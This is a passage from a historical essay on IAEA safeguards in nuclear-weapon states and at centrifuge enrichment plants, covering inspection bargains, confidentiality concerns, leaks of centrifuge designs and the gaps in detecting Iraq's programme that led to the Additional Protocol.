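Turning the promises into working agreements took more than a decade. Britain's agreement, to which Euratom was also a party, took effect in 1978. The IAEA's Board approved the American text in September 1976, and Carter sent it to the Senate in February 1978, but it did not take effect until 1980.

Both agreements exclude plants for reasons of national security and let the IAEA choose among the rest. For a new American plant, the procedure described by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, which licenses civilian plants, works like this:

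1. A company applies for a licence, and the NRC nominates the future plant for the list of eligible facilities.
2. Federal agencies decide whether the plant is associated with activities of direct national security significance. If it is, they leave it off.
3. The State Department sends the updated list to Congress and, if Congress does not object, to the IAEA.
4. The IAEA may select the plant for inspection, but has no duty to do so.

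Hanks explains in *Impact of Selection of a Nuclear Facility in the United States* that if the IAEA selects an American plant, the owner must complete a detailed questionnaire about its design. The American government can add plants to the list of eligible facilities or remove them as it sees fit.

Under Article III, a West German or Japanese company has no such chance of going uninspected. The nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013), considers the American and British agreements broad enough, in theory, to give the IAEA the access Johnson promised. The Chinese, French and Russian agreements are narrower. All five give the agency far fewer rights than it has in a country without nuclear weapons.

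The IAEA could not afford to inspect everything, so its choice of plants mattered a great deal. During the drafting of the model agreement, West Germany, Japan and Italy supported a proposal that would let the agency apply less than full inspection to American and British plants, except those of advanced design or those sensitive in international competition. The three governments evidently cared most about equal treatment in the kinds of plants where their own firms had the most secrets to protect.

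### How few plants it has chosen

According to the NRC's answers to frequently asked questions about IAEA safeguards, close to 300 American facilities are eligible for inspection. The IAEA has selected about 20 of them since 1980. It now inspects only one, a government storage vault at Savannah River in South Carolina.

According to another NRC page, inspectors visited 13 civilian sites licensed by the commission between 1980 and 2005, if its separate counts of six commercial power reactors, five plants making low-enriched uranium fuel and two projects that diluted highly enriched uranium are added together. The commission's question-and-answer page gives the total as 12. Four other selected plants report their material to the IAEA under a separate protocol.

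The five fuel plants are the best evidence that the offer helped make competition fairer. They made the same kind of product as West German and Japanese factories, and for a time they had to admit inspectors too. But the inspections ended, and the one remaining site has no foreign competitor.

The other nuclear-weapon states have also had few plants under inspection. The table counts the sites that Hiroshima for Peace lists for 2021, from the IAEA's annual report, as being under safeguards or holding safeguarded material:

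| State | Reactors | Enrichment | Fuel fabrication | Reprocessing | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Russia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Britain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 11 facilities in five countries. One of the two Chinese reactors was a research reactor, and it was no longer on the list by 2022. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in these states, so the table shows where inspectors may go but not how burdensome the inspections are.

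The difference for an individual firm can still be large. The model agreement allows up to 244 man-days of routine inspection a year at a plant making 400 tonnes of ordinary reactor fuel. An American plant of the same size that is eligible but not selected receives none.

Unlike American plants, British civilian plants were open to Euratom's inspectors once Britain joined Euratom in 1973, whether or not the IAEA chose to inspect them. The British nuclear industry therefore worked under much the same regional inspection as the West German one, with fewer IAEA visits.

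Britain had to replace this arrangement when it left Euratom. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* records that Britain signed a new agreement and an Additional Protocol with the IAEA in June 2018. The British nuclear regulator took over Euratom's safeguards duties on 31 December 2020, aiming to match Euratom's coverage and effectiveness. Since then a national inspectorate has been the main overseer of British plants, and IAEA safeguards there are still voluntary.

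The offers therefore did not equalize the burden of inspection. Britain came fairly close to bearing an equal burden while it belonged to Euratom, but because of Euratom's rules rather than Mulley's promise. In the United States, the IAEA gained the right to inspect a large industry but inspected only a small part of it.

### What full inspection would cost, and what it would verify

Hibbs gives money as the main reason. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the IAEA until 2009, had a policy of adding inspections in nuclear-weapon states only if the inspections brought a specific benefit or a member state would pay for them.

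Governments and commercial contracts have occasionally called for inspection of particular material in nuclear-weapon states. The United States paid the IAEA to verify the dilution of highly enriched uranium and to safeguard material it no longer needed for defence. Russia required safeguards at an enrichment plant it had supplied to China. Some commercial reprocessing contracts required them for plutonium in France and Britain. None of these arrangements was made to give West German or Japanese manufacturers fairer competition.

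In the 1990s governments began discussing a treaty to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, which would need inspections in the countries that had such weapons. The IAEA calculated that safeguarding all civilian nuclear activities in the five nuclear-weapon states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget.

In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States made a wider estimate, which Hibbs also reports. It included India, Pakistan and Israel, and covered about 875 locations in the eight states. Inspecting them would take 35,000 person-days a year. The IAEA then needed 8,200 for all its existing work, so its workload would have grown more than fivefold. By 2013 the usual estimate in Vienna was that verifying a production ban would cost about three times the safeguards budget, possibly more than $300 million a year, though newer methods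 might reduce this.

The IAEA would learn less for that money than it does elsewhere, because these states already have weapons. Inspecting one more American civilian plant would reveal very little as long as the government can use other plants that inspectors do not see.

The agency's formal findings have the same limit. For 2024, the agency concluded that safeguarded material in the selected facilities of the five states had stayed in peaceful use or had been withdrawn as their agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That conclusion does not cover the rest of those states' nuclear industries.

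Hibbs sees more value in inspecting every civilian plant, because the IAEA could then check that civilian material was not going into weapons. Such checks would be essential under a production ban. The partial inspections carried out so far are much less useful, except where someone wanted particular stocks of plutonium and uranium checked.

The earlier demonstrations probably did more for verification. The agency gained its first experience of a large power reactor at Yankee and of a reprocessing plant at West Valley. Inspectors could use what they learned in countries where a diversion would break the treaty. But those visits took place before Johnson's public offer and did not depend on it.

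### Did the promise reassure anyone?

When West Germany and Japan ratified the NPT, neither the British nor the American agreement was in force, and the IAEA's Board had not yet approved the American one, so the offers could have influenced the two governments only as promises. They seem to have had some influence, since the Japanese Foreign Ministry cited them in its case for ratification. The American promise, which Presidents Nixon and Ford had both reaffirmed, was useful to the ministry whether or not inspectors ever reached many American plants.

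Ungerer, the West German delegate in Vienna, was more cautious. He wrote in 1971 that fears about safeguards would disappear entirely only once the nuclear-weapon states were under safeguards too. By that standard, the offers were at best partly reassuring. The IAEA's later choices left the main inequality in place, so the word Grewe used in 1967, "mitigated", was about right.

Other countries have continued to ask the nuclear-weapon states to accept more safeguards. In 2010 the parties to the NPT agreed to call for wider safeguards in those states, but only under the existing voluntary agreements and "in the most economic and practical way possible". At the IAEA Board's June 2013 meeting, one governor urged all five nuclear-weapon states to widen their offers, especially to enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 2019 the non-aligned countries, a large group of mostly developing states, demanded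 that the nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

Hibbs doubts that governments will pay for wider inspection. Most advanced countries don't want a much larger safeguards budget, and neither do developing countries with little to inspect. The nuclear-weapon states could contribute more, but the governor who called for wider offers in 2013 also warned that relying on such contributions could weaken the agency's independence. Hibbs also doubts that wider inspection would win much new support for other arms control treaties, because most countries without nuclear weapons care far more about disarmament than about equal treatment under safeguards.

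## What happens when the machine itself is the secret?

The 1971 remedies suited an owner who wanted to hide one step, such as pressing fuel pellets. In a gas-centrifuge enrichment plant, the secret machines fill the main building. They can enrich uranium for weapons as well as for reactor fuel, so an inspector has good reason to ask what they are doing.

### Inside the cascade hall

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound, in a very fast rotor. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the uranium very little, so operators connect many in successive stages, an arrangement called a cascade.

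*Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) assumes a centrifuge that raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of 1.2. In natural uranium that ratio is about 0.0072. Eleven stages multiply it by 1.2¹¹, or about 7.4, which gives reactor fuel with 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapon-grade uranium takes more stages.

Uranium arrives and leaves in steel cylinders, which staff connect to feed and withdrawal stations outside the cascade hall. A visitor could therefore watch all the declared uranium pass without seeing a centrifuge. The owner's secrets are in the hall. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) lists the rotors, the bearings, the housings and the scoops that draw off the gas as highly sensitive. A casing normally hides these parts,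 but an uncovered instrument display could still show a visitor how the plant runs.

Knowledge of a centrifuge's design could help a competitor, but it could also help a government that wanted a bomb. A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s helped Pakistan towards a weapon. Better designs can also make a plant easier to hide because it needs fewer machines. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*, Iran's newer models can enrich more uranium with fewer machines than its original design. Secrecy at a centrifuge plant therefore served non-proliferation as well as the owner, whereas keeping a fuel maker's scrap rate secret served only the owner. An owner who simply disliked inspectors could also cite the proliferation risk as a respectable reason to keep them out.

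Inspectors most needed to see the area that owners most wanted to hide. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) studied a centrifuge plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. They concluded that frequent access to the cascade floor would provide most of the relevant safeguards information but could also expose the most technology.

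### Why watching the doors was not enough

The Karlsruhe method would have inspectors measure the cylinders and stay out of the hall. The IAEA checks cylinders, and the results are good for an honestly run plant of moderate size. According to Durst and colleagues, the agency aims to detect the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium within a year. For highly enriched uranium, which a bomb-maker can use directly, the goal is 25 kg within a month.

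Even the first of these goals is hard to meet at large plants. *Analysis of the Effectiveness of Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) considers a plant that takes in about 39,000 kg of uranium-235 a year in 690 cylinders of natural uranium. With an uncertainty of 0.2 per cent, the best the IAEA expects of any plant handling material in bulk, the standard deviation of the yearly balance is 79 kg. An alarm set at three standard deviations would sound only when about 237 kg appeared to be missing.

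Better scales would reduce that problem, but they would not show that somebody had rearranged the plant. Goldston and colleagues consider a large commercial plant in which the operator converts one-eighth of the machines to making weapon uranium while the rest go on making reactor fuel. Starting with ten days' stored production, the plant could make enough for about 17 bombs a month. The calculation is deliberately simple and leaves out the time needed to change the pipes. Even if the estimate is several times too high, an annual balance would come much too late.

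Undeclared uranium is a different problem because it need not disturb the material balance. Suppose the operator of the 690-cylinder plant secretly feeds in another 20 cylinders and removes the product. The accounts for the declared 690 will still balance. The extra product would be reactor-grade uranium, enriched to about 5 per cent. On Goldston and colleagues' idealized figures, taking it from there to weapon grade requires only about a quarter of the enrichment work needed when starting from natural uranium, and a small hidden plant could do that remaining work.

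Looking inside the hall is much more useful for detecting the production of highly enriched uranium than for detecting excess production of low-enriched uranium. To make highly enriched uranium, an operator has to change the connections between cascades, and radiation detectors can pick up the result. A cascade making too much low-enriched uranium looks exactly like one making the declared amount. Gordon and colleagues therefore judged that observing the enrichment itself would not help inspectors detect excess production. Inspectors would instead have to notice an undeclared cylinder or a feed connection that should not be there.

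### Six countries and 290 combinations

*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreement, above all about access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard safeguards approach for more than a decade. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by the American national laboratory PNNL, an IAEA official recalls that the matter came to a head at Almelo in the Netherlands, when his inspector asked to enter the enrichment plant and was refused. Inspectors could work outside, but he thought they could then give no assurance that the plant was not making uranium of higher enrichment.

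The countries with centrifuge technology set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project in November 1980 to settle the question. Its members were Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia, and the IAEA and Euratom inspectorates also took part. West Germany and Japan again favored narrower inspection. They disagreed with the United States about whether NPT safeguards were meant to detect undeclared material or activities at all.

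The three European members jointly owned their enrichment business through the company Urenco, but they did not have a common position. Walker found from released government documents that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would make a separate agreement with the IAEA for Almelo. Because the three governments shared the secret, its protection depended on the most accommodating of them.

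Gordon and colleagues wrote their study as an American contribution to the project. They combined instruments, purposes, places to stand and ways of dividing the work between inspectors and plant staff, which produced 290 combinations. They discarded 206 as irrelevant, ineffective or impracticable and merged the other 84 into ten strategies. These are some of them, with the estimated need to enter the building:

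| Method | Entry by inspectors |
|---|---|
| Inspectors carry instruments through the cascade area | Weekly to monthly |
| Inspectors carry instruments on the overhead crane | Weekly to monthly |
| Inspectors use both fixed and portable instruments in the cascade area | Quarterly |
| Inspectors install fixed radiation monitors in the cascade area | Quarterly to annually |
| Monitors on the roof, or looking through ports in the wall | Little or none |
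| Plant staff use the instruments and inspectors check them remotely | Little or none |

The estimates were preliminary, and the team warned that some of the strategies might prove impracticable. It had already rejected one idea, in which a plant employee would carry a camera through the hall while an inspector outside told him where to go. The team objected that the operator would control the equipment and might misrepresent the employee's location.

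The methods in the last two rows, which measure at the boundary, would have pleased owners most, but they had a weakness that better instruments could not fully remove. A roof monitor is useful only if the hall beneath it is still arranged as the inspectors think. Gordon and colleagues noted that someone might occasionally have to go inside to confirm this.

### Unannounced, but not often

The project concluded on 4 February 1983. In *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, a report based on the project's own text, Menzel calls the chosen method limited-frequency unannounced access. The owner lets inspectors into the cascade hall at times he cannot predict, and the inspectors accept that they will visit rarely and see only part of the hall. They continue to check the cylinders outside.

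According to the conference paper *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the members also concluded that the approach should apply equally to all holders of the technology. Those holders included the United States and Britain, so the agreement moved towards the equal treatment that West Germany and Japan had wanted since 1967.

According to Durst and colleagues, as of 2009 the IAEA typically made 4 to 14 such visits a year and asked to enter within two hours of notifying the national authorities. Two hours is long enough to cover a display or put away a drawing, but probably not to undo extensive changes to the pipework. Some countries did not admit inspectors at night, at weekends or on holidays, which made the visits easier to predict.

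Inside the cascade hall, inspectors look for feed or withdrawal equipment that should not be there and for cascades connected in a new order. They compare what they see with reference photographs kept at the plant in an enclosure sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities. They can measure the enrichment of the gas through the wall of a header, the pipe that serves a whole cascade. They can also wipe surfaces for particles of highly enriched uranium, a technique in use since 1996. The rules allow them to take gas samples from the cascades, but plants seldom permit it. Cameras are generally not allowed in the hall.

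The inspectors' route matters as much as their instruments. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) recommends fixed routes from which inspectors can see the necessary piping but not the proprietary technology. It accepts curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors away would not protect the secret well enough. Durst and colleagues advise designers to run the pipes overhead in clear view, or under removable hatches, and to label them by content. They state that the IAEA does not need to verify the internal design of the rotors, bearings, scoops and housings. It needs to know whether the plant can make something other than what the owner has declared, and inspectors can learn most of that from the piping.

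The protection such visits give depends heavily on their number. Suppose that misuse would be visible for 30 days and that visits fall at random through the year. The chance that at least one visit falls in those 30 days is about 29 per cent with four visits a year and about 70 per cent with 14. Later visits may still find particles left on surfaces, which improves the odds. A government planning to make a bomb would have to take either figure seriously, but four visits are hardly enough to meet a one-month detection goal.

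### What the bargain missed

The 1983 approach dealt with highly enriched uranium and the diversion of declared material, but not with undeclared feed, as *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009) points out. Two of the paper's four authors worked for the IAEA, so the criticism came partly from inside the agency. Given the West German and Japanese view of what safeguards were for, the omission is not very surprising.

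The IAEA's remedy relies on timing and requires no further view of the machines. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, describe a secure electronic "mailbox" where the operator files a declaration every day. The operator cannot retract an entry and must keep each declared cylinder in an agreed place for a set time. Inspectors arrive at short notice and compare the cylinders with the entries. An operator running extra uranium through the plant therefore has to decide what to declare before knowing whether inspectors are coming. The IAEA tried this successfully at Urenco's plant in Gronau, Germany.

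### The panels at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to start an enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges that its navy had developed. It put panels in front of the machines and refused to let IAEA inspectors look behind them. The Brazilian government said the design was its own and commercially valuable, and that inspectors could verify the plant by measuring the uranium and examining the pipes outside the panels. The IAEA wanted a fuller view so that it could be sure nobody was feeding in or drawing off uranium behind the panels.

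Inspectors visited in October, and the two sides reached an understanding in November. The inspectors would see the pipes, valves and connections leading to and from the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges. Some critics suspected that Brazil was hiding where the design had come from rather than protecting an original design. Others, including Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American research group, worried that Iran could claim the same privilege.

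Brazil had a fair technical case, since inspectors elsewhere do not see inside a centrifuge either. The important question was whether the panels also hid places where somebody could attach a pipe, and a settlement that exposed the connections answered much of that concern. The objection about precedent is harder to dismiss. The 1983 bargain was supposed to bind every owner equally, and an owner who negotiates separate terms for what inspectors can see in the hall gives the next owner a reason to try. By 2010, as Boyer and Erpenbeck note in their paper, the IAEA was using different approaches in Brazil, China and Iran from the one it used at Urenco's plants.

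### Can instruments replace the visit?

Stoltenberg's 1967 question, whether instruments could replace inspectors, has come up again as centrifuge plants have grown. One answer is the on-line enrichment monitor, which the IAEA was beginning to install in 2016. It sits on a pipe outside the cascade hall and measures the radiation from uranium-235 and the temperature and pressure of the gas to calculate the enrichment. Goldston and colleagues' model plant would need 24 monitors, one on each feed, product and waste pipe of its eight units. Combined with continuous weighing of the cylinders, the monitors could quickly show that a unit had stopped making its normal product.

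Continuous weighing doesn't require anyone to see a centrifuge, but the data can reveal another secret, the rate at which gas flows through the plant. In their paper, Boyer and Erpenbeck treat this rate as proprietary and make the use of some weighing data conditional on protecting it. The operator also owns the weighing equipment, so the IAEA cannot treat the readings as fully independent.

The technology is still developing. By 2019, Urenco's plant at Capenhurst in England had removed an older type of enrichment monitor and was waiting for a replacement. The site now houses an IAEA centre for testing verification equipment and training staff, which Urenco and its partners created by reopening a retired centrifuge plant. World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* gave 2025 as the year the centre would be fully operational. Engineers there can test instruments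 on real centrifuge equipment without exposing a working commercial plant.

Goldston and colleagues favour these instruments but do not expect them to replace the hall visit. An operator can tell the IAEA that he has shut a unit for maintenance, and a monitor on an idle pipe cannot show whether that is true. They suggest seals on critical connections and detectors for the gases that escape when somebody opens a pipe. If those raised suspicion, the agency would still have to send an inspector into the hall.

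## Did inspectors leak secrets, and what did the protections cost?

No case has become public of an IAEA or Euratom inspector passing a firm's process to a competitor. If the critics of 1967 had judged the danger correctly, this should have happened at least once. IAEA inspectors had been visiting commercial reactors for almost twenty years by 1983, when the centrifuge countries agreed to let inspectors into the cascade hall.

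Information did leak in other ways. An IAEA inspector shared his worries about Iraq with the American government, American intelligence used a UN inspection body for its own purposes, and employees in the centrifuge industry passed designs to Pakistan and Iraq. Only the employees took the kind of industrial secrets that West German and Japanese firms had feared losing.

### What the absence of a case can show

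In *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), a US Department of Energy-funded history of the Additional Protocol, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck write that they are not aware of any breach of the IAEA's duty to protect commercial secrets. They mention this in passing and do not present it as the result of a search. Spain's delegate told the negotiating committee much the same in 1996.

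The lack of reported leaks is weak evidence that none occurred. A company might never learn how it lost a secret, or might know and prefer not to tell its customers. The agency's own files are also hard to see, so a complaint settled quietly in Vienna could stay unknown for decades. McIntosh and Burr (2015), in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, found that the Board decided in 1996 to release its documents after two years, but never announced the decision and seldom acted on it.

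The lack of publicly known leaks is stronger evidence that there were few if leaks were likely to come out. Suppose each leak had a one in ten chance of becoming public. The chance that all of them stayed hidden would be about 35 per cent for ten leaks and about 4 per cent for thirty. If each leak had only a one in a hundred chance of becoming public, even thirty would probably all stay hidden.

The chance that a theft would be exposed was probably not that small, because governments that disliked inspections had strong reason to publicize one. In 1996 Germany and Japan both pressed for stricter confidentiality rules, and their best argument would have been a case of an inspector stealing secrets from a German or Japanese firm. Neither government cites such a case in Rosenthal and colleagues' detailed account of the debate. Frequent commercial theft therefore looks unlikely, though a few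 undiscovered cases remain possible.

### An inspector who warned Washington

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Nine days later Roger Richter, an American inspector in the IAEA's Middle East section, resigned to testify to the US Senate. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Likelihood Emerges State Dept May Never Report on Review of U.S. Arms*, a State Department spokesman admitted that the American mission to the IAEA had received a report from Richter in 1980 warning that Iraq planned to build a nuclear weapon.

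The day before Richter testified, Senator Alan Cranston presented IAEA documents to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. According to JTA's *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents Showing Iraq Could Have Produced Up to Three*, he argued that the reactor could have made enough plutonium for up to three bombs a year and that inspectors would probably have missed it.

The model agreement forbids the IAEA from passing what it learns to any state, with narrow exceptions that do not cover an inspector briefing his own government. But the official reply to Richter, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), disputes his conclusions without accusing him of breaking confidentiality. Although headed "IAEA comments", the reply takes the point of view of the American government, which had received his report.

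The agency's own answer came in *Safeguards and Tamuz*, where Gruemm, the head of its safeguards department, defended the planned inspections in some detail. He explained that he could go beyond the agency's "very tight rules" because so much about the reactor was already public. Even so, he would not publish the reactor's layout, and printed a diagram of a similar French reactor at Saclay instead.

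Richter's disclosure concerned a possible bomb, and nobody suggested that he had sold a French company's designs to an American one. But he was an American inspector who reported to the American government while still working for the IAEA, and officials in the Euratom capitals had worried in 1967 that American and British inspectors would serve their own countries. A less scrupulous inspector could have passed on a drawing in the same way. Given this case, the statement that confidentiality had never been a problem seems too broad, unless it refers only to commercial secrets.

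### Intelligence services and insiders

After the 1991 Gulf War the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq far wider powers than any safeguards agreement did. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons, and a new UN Special Commission dealt with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Both relied on intelligence from governments. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that information had also passed from inspectors to governments, and that American intelligence had used the commission's eavesdropping operation to listen to Iraqi communications for its own purposes. American officials said they had been helping the commission overcome Iraqi concealment.

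In this case an inspection body was used for espionage, and that damaged trust in inspectors generally. But the commission borrowed much of its staff and equipment from governments, and it was inspecting a state that was hiding weapons despite Security Council orders. A fuel manufacturer in Hanau faced different inspectors and a different kind of curiosity.

The best-known theft of European enrichment technology did not involve an inspector. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in Urenco. Khan translated German centrifuge documents as part of his job and visited the plant at Almelo. He left for Pakistan in December 1975, taking knowledge of the designs and of the firms that supplied the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict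 because the authorities had not served the summons properly. Euratom's agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1977, more than a year after he left.

German centrifuge secrets reached Iraq in a similar way. In the late 1980s former employees of MAN, a company that had worked on centrifuges for Urenco, supplied Iraq with drawings and advice. In 1999 a German court convicted one of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, of treason.

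Limits on inspectors would not have stopped Khan or Schaab. An employee can study a machine for years, ask colleagues how it works and take papers home, while an inspector visits a few times a year with an escort. The two cases suggest that a firm worried about its centrifuge designs had more to gain from watching its staff and subcontractors than from shortening an inspector's route. They do not show that inspectors are more honest, because there are many more employees than inspectors.

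### Iran's accusations

Iran's dispute with the IAEA in 2025 concerned intelligence and war. In June, shortly before Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents and claimed these showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom were later killed. After the attack, Iranian officials accused the Director General, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the ground for it with a critical report, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

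Grossi replied that nobody could believe an IAEA report had caused the war, and that its contents were not new. He also complained in June that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents some years earlier. He called this bad and incompatible with cooperation.

The claim about names is hard to judge from the names themselves, because the Security Council had published those of two leading figures, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi, in a 2007 sanctions list. Israel did not need an inspector to learn those two. If Iran's charge were true, the disclosure would have been to a hostile government, with far worse consequences than a lost contract. Grossi's charge concerns a different weakness, since somebody can steal files even from an honest inspectorate.

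### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Richter also warned the Senate that inspectors could check only what France and Iraq had declared, according to JTA's *Nuclear Expert Says International Inspection Agency Could Not Have Detected an Iraqi*. They could not look at the Italian-supplied "hot cells", shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. The visa requirement ruled out surprise visits, and since 1976 Iraq had admitted only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors, although it had recently approved a Frenchman.

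That last complaint shows a drawback of the right to refuse inspectors, which a government can use to avoid an inspector who is too good at his job as well as one who might steal secrets. The United States had recommended this right to West Germany as a protection against communist spies, but Iraq could use it to choose inspectors from countries it considered friendly. The United States replied that collusion was extremely unlikely, and Richter's testimony does not prove it.

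Gruemm answered that the hot cells would come under safeguards once they held nuclear material, and that any large production of plutonium in the reactor would have been obvious. He was probably right that it would have been hard to hide, because surrounding the core with uranium would have changed its visible layout and used up several cores of French fuel a year. But his answer covered only the declared reactor, and Iraq later put most of its effort elsewhere.

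After the Gulf War, inspectors found nuclear work in Iraq that routine inspections had missed. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at its Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), the first volume of the same history. In other buildings on the site, some next to the inspected ones, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium, made uranium compounds and tested equipment for enriching uranium with large magnets. Iraq was also building or running larger plants at undeclared sites around the country.

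The history identifies several gaps in the rules. They did not all come from the dispute over industrial secrets, as the last column of this table tries to show:

| What Iraq hid | The gap | Connection with industrial secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work elsewhere at Tuwaitha | Routine inspectors went only to strategic points in declared plants | Strong |
| Manufacture of parts for enrichment machines | The agreement covered nuclear material, not equipment | Partial, since West Germany had asked for checks on materials rather than facilities |
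| Enrichment plants under construction | Iraq owed design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived | Weak |
| More than 100 tons of home-produced uranium concentrate | Full safeguards began at a later stage of purification | Weak, since the aim was mainly to save effort |
| Imported equipment | Exporting states did not have to report it to the IAEA | Weak |

If the 1971 negotiators had let inspectors go anywhere on a declared site, instead of limiting them to strategic points, inspectors at Tuwaitha would have had a fair chance of finding the laboratory work. They would still have had no reason to visit Tarmiya, where Iraq built one of its two production plants for magnetic enrichment, because it was not on any declared site. The protection for commercial secrets therefore helped to hide the laboratory work, but it does much less to explain why nobody found the plants.

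### Why didn't the agency ask to look?

The IAEA could legally go beyond the strategic points by requesting a special inspection, but governments and officials had come to see this as a confrontation that needed a compelling case. By early 1993 the agency had carried out only one, at the invitation of a Romanian government that wanted to clear up its predecessor's activities. The agency also did not systematically study published information, and it rarely used its right to check a plant's design again after the plant had opened.

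The United States shared the agency's narrow view of its job. In its 1981 reply to Richter, it argued that inspectors could not reasonably "roam across a country" looking for undeclared plants, and that checking declared material was the only feasible approach. By then Washington was also defending the limits on access that West Germany and Japan had worked hard to get. In the same reply, it insisted that the IAEA had the right and duty to ensure safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material in a country, but it did not explain how inspectors could do that if the state left something out of its declaration and nobody looked for it.

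To request a special inspection, the agency also has to name a specific location. At least one government suspected Tarmiya before the Gulf War, and several were tracking Iraq's secret purchases of centrifuge equipment in 1990, but they did not share this information with the agency. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest this was partly because the information about purchases did not identify particular buildings. They also doubt that the agency could have acted on the suspicion about Tarmiya without much stronger proof. The suspicion was partly wrong, since the first inspection team after the war went there expecting centrifuges.

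In North Korea, by comparison, the IAEA detected a false declaration in 1992 and 1993 under an agreement of the 1971 type. North Korea said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's samples indicated several operations, and American satellite photographs showed two possible undeclared waste stores. When the agency requested a special inspection of the stores, North Korea refused, and neither the Board nor the Security Council could make it open them.

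The old agreement thus allowed detection when the agency had good samples and another government's photographs. But North Korea's suspicious buildings stood close to declared plants, which made detection easier than it would have been at Tarmiya. The comparison suggests that missing intelligence and the agency's timidity deserve at least as much blame for the failure in Iraq as the legal limits on access. It also shows that better detection does not guarantee that inspectors will be let in.

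### A new bargain

The agency began with powers it already had. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections, but expected them only "on rare occasions". The representative of newly reunified Germany regretted that the decision did not mention information from other governments, and argued that the Director General had a responsibility to use all available information, whatever its source. That year the agency also began to require design information much earlier.

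The objection of 1967 persisted after the Cold War had ended and most of the plants it was meant to protect were gone. German support weakened when the proposals extended further into industry. In 1993 Germany's governor on the IAEA board worried that the agency would come to look like an "international police force". Rosenthal and colleagues cite the German researcher Oliver Meier, who wrote that his government stalled at first and changed its position only after President Bill Clinton telephoned Chancellor Helmut Kohl. Schaper, in *Preventing Nuclear Proliferation*, attributes much of Germany's lingering resentment to "perceived or real competitive disadvantages" for its nuclear industry, and finds the same resentment in this debate.

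A committee of IAEA members negotiated the Additional Protocol between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it in May. A state that accepts it must tell the agency about uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of listed equipment such as centrifuge parts. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site, and inspectors can ask to enter any of them. At Tuwaitha, this would have included the buildings next to the ones they inspected. Inspectors can also seek access to related places elsewhere if a question or inconsistency arises.

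Industrial states hoped for more than secrecy in return. The agency's advisory group on safeguards had endorsed the principle that a better chance of finding undeclared plants would allow fewer routine inspections of declared ones. The nuclear-weapon states also had to offer to accept at least some of the measures, and Rosenthal and colleagues think the protocol could not have passed otherwise. The United States offered the most, while China and Russia offered only measures connected with countries that had no nuclear weapons.

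### How much warning?

The IAEA Secretariat first proposed that inspectors already on a site could visit another building there without advance notice. Japan, Germany and Belgium asked for 24 hours' notice in every case. They argued, partly on practical grounds, that the building might hold no nuclear material and that the officials escorting the inspectors might not have permission to enter it themselves.

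The Secretariat replied that it would be unreasonable, for example, to make an inspector in a control room wait 24 hours to see what was behind a door, but that a neighbouring building not in daily use might take some time to open. In field trials, inspectors had got into such places within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. The countries in those trials had volunteered, so the figure shows that quick access was practicable but doesn't show that a reluctant government would grant it.

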